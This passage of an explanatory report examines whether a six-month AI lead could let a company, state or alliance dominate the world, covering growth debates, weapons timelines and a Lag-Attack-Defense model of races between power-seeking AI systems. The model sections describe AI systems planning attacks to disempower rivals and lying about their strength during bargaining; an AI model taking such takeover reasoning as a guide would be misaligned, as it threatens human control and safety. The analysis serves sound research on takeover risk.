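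Davidson considers diffusion the most convincing objection to his argument. Buyers can learn from robots and chips by taking them apart. He also expects AI to be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI might direct German workers using German machines to build robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. The American government could ban such exports, but American companies would lose a lot of income and their customers might turn to Chinese competitors.

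In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo said that people would still copy at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than usual, engineers elsewhere might need months to copy a product that was already obsolete. Davidson answered that those engineers would have AI to help them, which they might buy from the leader or from a competitor in the leader's own country.

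He accepted that AI six months behind might not be enough. He estimated that if software improved as quickly as in AI 2027, a six-month lead could give the leader about a million times as much effective computing power. Germany's ability to copy American technology would then depend on whether it could buy the best American AI. A single company that developed both the AI and the new products would have good reason to refuse to sell it, but several competing AI companies might undercut one another to make the sale.

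### Factories, energy and raw materials

The leader still has to turn its software lead into factories and robots, even if rivals can't copy the software in time. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how long this would take. Davidson thinks software progress might slow down long before industrial growth does, giving other countries time to obtain equally good AI. Kokotajlo expects software progress and industrial growth to overlap, so the leader would already control most of the capital useful for further growth by the time its rivals caught up in software.

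Kokotajlo thinks there is between a 5% and 50% chance that a superintelligence could design and build microscopic robots within three months. Davidson agrees that the chance is above 5%, but he finds it hard to know whether physical capital (machines, buildings and equipment) could double in less than three months so soon after the burst of software progress.

Some suppliers could also hold out for a better offer. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson notes that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader and deal with the next project six months later. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could buy ASML, steal its data or hire away its suppliers. Davidson replies that much of ASML's knowledge is in people's heads or on computers without an internet connection, and that replacing the company would take many months. If so, a six-month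 lead might be too short to work around even one supplier that refuses to sell.

Energy and materials eventually limit growth as well. In the two-economy example, if neither economy could grow beyond 110, the leader would stop there with 92% of total output. The follower would reach the same limit after a delay equal to the leader's original lead in time, and each would then have half of total output.

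The leader could prevent this by using its temporary advantage to claim unowned resources. Davidson notes that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, its share would stay high even after it lost its technological lead. He leaves open whether a country with only 60% of output could claim nearly all of that energy, since the others would have an obvious reason to resist.

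### The same lead for a company, a state and an alliance

A six-month lead helps a project more if the project is already large. The table shows how quickly a leader must keep doubling in size to match everyone else combined, assuming that its economy grows for six months while the rest of the world stands still. Size means share of physical capital for the company and share of world output for the other possible leaders.

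| Leader | Starting share of the world | Growth needed | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with $1 trillion of physical capital | 0.25% | 400-fold | 3 weeks |
| Small state | 0.5% | 200-fold | 3.5 weeks |
| China | 20% | Fourfold | 3 months |
| United States | 25% | Threefold | Almost 4 months |
| United States and its allies | More than 50% | None | None |

Davidson estimates that physical capital would double in about a year just after AGI arrives. At that rate, a six-month lead would raise the American share from 25% to 32%, or the Chinese share from 20% to 26%, both well short of half.

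A company would have to grow the most. Davidson supposes that it has a monopoly on advanced AI and nine months to turn $1 trillion of physical capital into more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. Doubling every month would give it $512 trillion. If others developed equally good AI before the company passed everyone else's total, the rest of the world would build more machines, learn more from building them, and stay ahead.

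In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson later decided that the clock should start when software progress slows, by which time the company would have better AI than he had first assumed. He now thinks a company would most plausibly succeed with a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that doubled in number every month at first, then faster. The acceleration is essential, because with a constant doubling time of one month, $250 billion would become only $16 trillion in six months. To reach $400 trillion, each doubling would have to take roughly 13% less time than the last. He would still bet against the company, but less heavily than before.

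The company has an advantage in coordination, because it can refuse any sale that would help its rivals catch up. But it would need the government to leave it alone while it gained industrial power it could convert into military power. Kokotajlo also doubts that a company could take over the world by selling products, however good, because it would eventually attract enough attention for governments to tax or nationalise it, or for others to copy it.

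Kokotajlo is more optimistic about small states than Davidson is. He argues that even Israel might outgrow the world from a six-month lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he noticed that if Israel had 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much as Israel, the United States would probably catch up quickly. He therefore had to assume that the United States would still need six months to build a superintelligence. The length of a small state's lead thus depends partly on the size of its rivals.

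A large state starts much closer to half of world output, but its companies compete with one another and want to sell abroad. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), whose title borrows a historian's phrase for Europe's economic rise over China, reviews the American government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. To outgrow the world, the United States would also have to block many profitable exports, including those to friendly democracies. Davidson thinks this would conflict with many American values. He thinks the country would be more likely to do it if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

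An alliance led by the United States could pass half of world output without a lead in AI, as long as it stayed together and kept its technology from everyone else. Davidson thinks this is probably the most likely way to outgrow the rest of the world, and regards existing restrictions on chip exports as a first step. But more countries could leak or sell the technology, and no single member would necessarily control the result.

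### Whether size is enough

One reader of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested that domination requires at most half of world output, because an AI that controlled that much could probably conquer the rest by ordinary military force. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, disagrees. In an exchange with Davidson, he pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country, largely because both have nuclear weapons.

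Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. He replied that an economy large enough to outgrow the rest of the world would also have far better technology, which would probably let it remove its rivals' ability to retaliate at some point.

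## Can the leader act before its rivals can defend themselves?

Davidson's reply leaves open how long the leader would need to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate, and what the rivals could do in the meantime. If the leader needs two years and its rivals can protect themselves in one, the leader's superior technology may not be decisive.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled such a race between two autonomous, power-seeking AI systems to find out whether one or both would survive. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model compares lengths of time instead of levels of capability.

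### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

In the model, an attack is any action that permanently disempowers an opponent that has no defence in place. Takeoff, used in a slightly different sense from Bostrom's, begins when an AI system with general intelligence comes into existence and ends when the system is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. This may happen before the system becomes superintelligent.

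The model uses four lengths of time:

- Lag time (LT) runs from the start of the leader's takeoff to the start of the rival's.
- Takeoff time (TT) is how long each takeoff lasts.
- Attack time (AT) is how long the leader needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the rival needs after its takeoff to plan a defence and put it in place.

Counting from the day the leader's takeoff begins, the leader can attack after TT + AT. The rival starts LT later, so its defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if it attacks first:

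**TT + AT < LT + TT + DT**

Subtracting TT from both sides gives:

**AT < LT + DT**

The length of takeoff doesn't affect who is ready first, because a longer takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally. With a six-month lag, a leader that needs four months to attack will win whether each takeoff lasts a week or ten years. The lag also means that the rival must prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack. If both take a year, the leader strikes six months before the rival is ready.

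Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that the Lag-Attack-Defense model contradicts Bostrom's argument about slow and fast stages of takeoff. Bostrom expects a leader to win if its rival is still weak when the leader finishes. In the model, a rival that has completed its defence is safe however weak it is, so the shape of the takeoff makes no difference. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open which approach is better. Bostrom's seems more realistic if a much more capable leader could break through a defence that would stop an equal.

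Takeoff time also cancels out only if both takeoffs are the same length. Suppose the leader's takeoff lasts 12 months, but the rival copies some of the leader's methods and finishes its own in nine. A rival that started six months behind would then finish only three months behind, and the gap at the finish is the one that matters.

### Putting numbers into the model

Nobody knows how long any of these steps would take, but rough guesses are enough to estimate the leader's chance of winning. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months, and attack and defence times of days, and who thinks there is a 92% chance that at least one of these conditions holds. The leader's chance of winning would then be at least 92%, because it also wins when the attack takes longer than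 either the lag or the defence time but less than the two combined.

A more precise method assumes that each length of time follows a normal distribution with a given average and standard deviation. The table shows two of their examples, with standard deviations after the ± signs. The units could be days.

| Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Probability that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
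| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | Almost 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | About 0.003 |

The leader's margin is LT + DT − AT. With a lag of 60, the margin averages 57 with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so the leader is practically certain to win. With a lag of 15, the margin averages −12 with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The leader then wins only if the margin is at least 2.75 standard deviations above average, which happens about three times in a thousand.

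The results are clear-cut partly because the standard deviations are small. Nobody could forecast the lag between two future AI projects to within a few days. Doubling every standard deviation in the lower row would raise the leader's chance from 0.003 to about 0.08.

A shortage of resources can reverse the outcome. In another of their examples, the attack takes 100, the defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The leader wins because its attack is ready at 100, just before the rival's defence is ready at 101. If both AI systems have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the defence 75. The lag is still 51, so the rival's defence is ready at 126 and the rival survives.

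The shortage helps the rival because attacking takes longer than defending, and the difference grows from 50 to 75, which is longer than the lag. If defending took longer than attacking, the leader would win however scarce resources became. By the same arithmetic, a short lead could matter more in a fast-moving world. Suppose an attack would ordinarily take ten years and a defence five. A six-month lag would be far too short for the leader to win, but it would be enough if both became more than ten times faster and the lag stayed the same. However, Kokotajlo found that the lag may shrink as progress speeds up.

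Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that defending would take longer than attacking. They rely on research in computer security, where a defender with few resources may not find the weakness that an attacker has found. The balance may shift towards the defender as both sides invest more, because the defender can eventually repair most of its weaknesses. Developers could also start these repairs before an AI system is finished, which would shorten the time needed for defence.

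### When a leader that could win holds back

The basic model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can. In a more realistic version, it attacks only if it expects to do better by attacking. Let p be its estimate of the chance of winning, V the value it places on victory, F the value of a failed attack, and N the value of not attacking. The leader attacks if:

**p × V + (1 − p) × F > N**

Say victory is worth 100 to the leader and leaving the rival alone is worth 20. The worse failure would be, the more confident the leader must be of success before it acts.

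| Value of a failed attack | Chance of winning needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|
| 20, no worse than not attacking | Any chance at all |
| 0 | More than 20% |
| −300 | More than 80% |
| −3,000 | More than 97% |

A leader that was 92% sure of winning would attack in the first three rows but not in the last. It might hold back even if its lead was long enough for the attack to succeed, because it could not be sure of this beforehand.

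An AI system whose attack failed might lose its trade with others or face retaliation. A state that attacked a nuclear power could suffer far greater harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI. In the standoff, the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with the damage a nuclear war would do, and rises further if the other side can credibly strike back. If only the prize and the damage mattered, a strike with a 90% chance of success would be worthwhile for a prize one-ninth as large as the damage. At a 10% chance, the prize would have to be nine times as large as the damage.

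The paper argues that a race to AGI has no such restraint, because whoever first has an AGI that serves its aims will completely dominate the loser. This assumes that the leader's attack time is close to zero. If the leader needed even a year to turn its AGI into military power, a rival's nuclear weapons and the threat to use them would still work during that year.

Even a victory can have drawbacks that make it less valuable. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Winter-Levy said that American leaders didn't use their nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union partly because they thought the public would not tolerate it and partly because they did not want to look like the aggressor.

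The rival has an easier decision. Preparing a defence would take some of its resources, but being attacked without one would destroy it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect the rival to prepare a defence even if it thinks it will probably finish too late.

### Changing the other assumptions

The basic model has one attacker and one defender. If both sides can attack or defend, the rival might attack the leader. Because the rival starts later, its attack succeeds only if its attack time plus the leader's lead time (AT + LT) is less than the leader's defence time (DT). With a six-month lag and a two-month attack, the leader's defence would have to take more than eight months, and the leader would also have to refrain from attacking in the meantime. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a rival would rarely take the risk.

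They also expect the leader to prefer attacking to defending, because they consider a failed attack about as good for it as a successful defence. In both cases, the two sides survive as enemies. This comparison is plausible for AI systems that can't hurt each other much once they have defences, but not for states with nuclear weapons, for which a failed attack could be the worst outcome.

A leader may not know that it is leading. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of an AI system that is certain of a six-month gap but thinks it equally likely to be ahead or behind. Suppose an attack takes three months and a defence takes two. The system would win if it were ahead, but if it were behind, it would attack too late and might be destroyed before it could act. Its chance of winning is therefore one half instead of certain, and it needs a defence more. The uncertainty makes both sides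 more cautious, so secrecy about who is ahead could prevent an attack.

This conclusion assumes that the two sides can't bargain. Political scientists usually think that better information helps prevent wars, because states that agree on who would win can settle on terms that reflect the likely outcome. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that rival AI systems could reach such a settlement, because each would have reasons to lie about its strength and the leader could accept a concession and then attack anyway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely in a conflict between AI and humanity, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. States have more experience of making agreements and checking that others keep them, but they would find it just as hard to judge the strength of another country's AI.

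More rivals make victory harder. The leader has to attack each rival before that rival can defend itself, and dividing resources among several attacks may slow them all. If each attack had a 90% chance of success, independently of the rest, the leader would have a 59% chance of defeating five rivals and a 35% chance of defeating ten. The chances would be better if all the rivals had the same weaknesses, and worse if they were very different.

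The model treats outcomes as certain. An attack always works against a rival with no defence and always fails against one with a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing this rule with a probability. One of their formulas depends on the ratio between the resources that the two sides spend on the conflict:

**probability that the leader wins = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)**

Here C₁ and C₂ are the leader's and the rival's resources, and m measures how strongly an advantage in resources affects the chance of winning. If m is 1, a leader with 1.4 times its rival's resources has a 58% chance of winning, while one with 261 times as much has a 99.6% chance. The shape of growth would then matter after all, as Bostrom thought, because it determines the ratio of their resources.

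Another of their formulas depends on the difference between C₁ and C₂. If both sides grow exponentially with a constant lag, the ratio stays the same while the difference keeps growing. A leader that waited would gain nothing under the ratio formula but would become almost certain to win under the difference formula.

Finally, the model has only one round, so once the rival has a defence, it is safe for good. In a longer conflict, the leader could look for a way around the defence, and the rival could improve it.

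### From research to deployed weapons

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had cyber conflict in mind, where a completed plan might take effect almost at once. They doubt the model suits a conflict that resembles a conventional war. The model can still help with timing if a state's attack time includes the time it needs, after its AI reaches the necessary level, to design and test new weapons, produce enough of them, and train its forces to use them.

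These steps are currently very slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the American government's audit office, examined 104 of the country's most expensive weapons programmes. Major programmes took an average of more than 12 years to deliver a capability, and GAO expects the average to rise. Even the delays can be longer than a typical lead in AI. The first operational use of the MQ-25, an uncrewed naval aircraft, is two and a half years late, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026).

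Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the rival can't start on its defence until it has equally good AI. The rival then has AT − LT to finish its defence. The table shows how long that is for several attack times.

| Leader's attack time | Time the rival has for its defence |
|---|---|
| 12 years, the American average | 11 years 6 months |
| 14 months, the average at ten times the speed | 8 months |
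| 6 months, a five-year programme at ten times the speed | None |
| 6 weeks, the average at 100 times the speed | None |

At the present pace, a six-month research lead would expire long before the leader had any new weapons. But if the rival's defence took 12 years to build, as the leader's weapons would, it would be ready six months too late. The rival survives only if it can build its defence faster than the leader can build its weapons, or start sooner.

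AI might not speed up every step equally. If design took eight of the 12 years and became 100 times faster, but testing and production still took four years, the weapon would arrive just over four years after work began. The United States has a rapid pathway for weapons that is intended to take no more than five years. But of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology, and GAO found that this was delaying delivery. A weapon newly invented by an AI system would also be immature until someone had built and tested it.

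The 12-year average reflects peacetime budgets and management, so it is a poor guide to what a government could do in an emergency. The armed services have also been trying to shorten it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in December 2026, describes reforms they began in 2025 because weapons were arriving too slowly to keep pace with technology. A leader could also avoid most of the delay if software running on its existing equipment could give it a decisive advantage.

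### How fast could production grow?

If the leader does need new equipment, it may have to build factories first. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that building a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car factory would take six to ten months. A leader that needed new factories would therefore spend its six-month lead building them. However, some products, including drones, can be made in large numbers without new factories.

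Wars have sometimes made production grow much faster. During the Second World War, the growth of American fighter aircraft output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. At the wartime rate, annual output would rise by about two thirds in six months. But the United States needed four years to build up synthetic rubber production from almost nothing, even with enormous government funding.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion and that robots don't build other robots. Without those limits, growth could be faster. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes how this could happen in three stages. At first, AI would direct human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Later, robots would replace the workers, and robot factories using present-day technology could reproduce themselves about once a year. Finally, very small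 machines could build almost any structure that physics allows.

Most of this would happen too slowly to make a six-month lead decisive. If output rose tenfold in three years at a steady rate, it would grow by 47% in the first six months. If robot factories doubled every year, six months would add 41%. The very small machines might reproduce much faster, but the leader would have to develop them before its rivals caught up.

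*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates a similar doubling time from official US statistics on what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today, people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers. An economy run by robots could reinvest far more. Binder calculates that it would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

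This rate applies to an economy that has already replaced its workers. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double its total output, because it has few robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time and two more to double again. Binder assumes no new technology, so a leader with superintelligent engineers might grow faster.

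Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year gives the leader four times its rivals' production. A six-month head start would be a narrow advantage in a war decided by numbers.

The leader in AI might not be the first to expand production. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether a country could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. This could happen if the country that is behind in AI builds factories faster. Suppose a Western country has a six-month lead in AI and immediately starts building a factory that takes two years. A Chinese rival that starts six months later and builds in six to nine months would finish 9 to 12 months earlier. The Western country could stay ahead by converting car factories, but its lead in AI alone would not be enough.

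### A rival that already has a defence

A state with nuclear forces that could survive an attack already has the means to deter one, but it has to keep that deterrent effective as the leader's technology improves. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the outcome depends on how quickly AI progress gives the leader a military advantage, compared with how quickly threatened states adapt. If they adapt too slowly, which could happen because takeoff is fast or because their governments are slow, they will be vulnerable for a time.

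Such a state may not need equally good AI to adapt. Winter-Levy thinks that many of the available countermeasures are fairly simple. The state can therefore begin when it notices the threat, instead of waiting for its own takeoff. If W is the time from the end of the leader's takeoff until the rival notices, the leader succeeds only if:

**AT < W + DT**

In this comparison, the outcome depends on how long each side needs and when the rival notices, rather than on how far behind the rival's AI is. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to build a force that could disarm its rival, and the rival needs 12 months to protect its weapons against that force. If the rival notices after three months, it will be ready at month 15, even if its AI is still years behind. If it notices only at month 18, it will not be ready until month 30, six months too late.

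A large industrial build-up would be hard to hide, so Winter-Levy expects rivals to see the physical changes and have more time to respond. They might not notice if the leader only became better at analysing intelligence it already collected. A leader that could gain its advantage this way would have a shorter attack time and a better chance of surprise. A simple countermeasure might also fail against a far more capable opponent, in which case the rival's AI lag would matter again.

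The leader would also face delays. Winter-Levy pointed out that armed forces adopt a technology more slowly than researchers invent it, since they have to test it, revise their plans and rehearse thousands of steps. Nikita Lalwani, a former technology director at the White House National Security Council, added that nobody can test a disarming strike on the real target beforehand. She doubted that a president would accept an AI system's finding that it had located every weapon without checking it. Checking would take time, and the leader would have to start again if the rival changed its defences during the checks.
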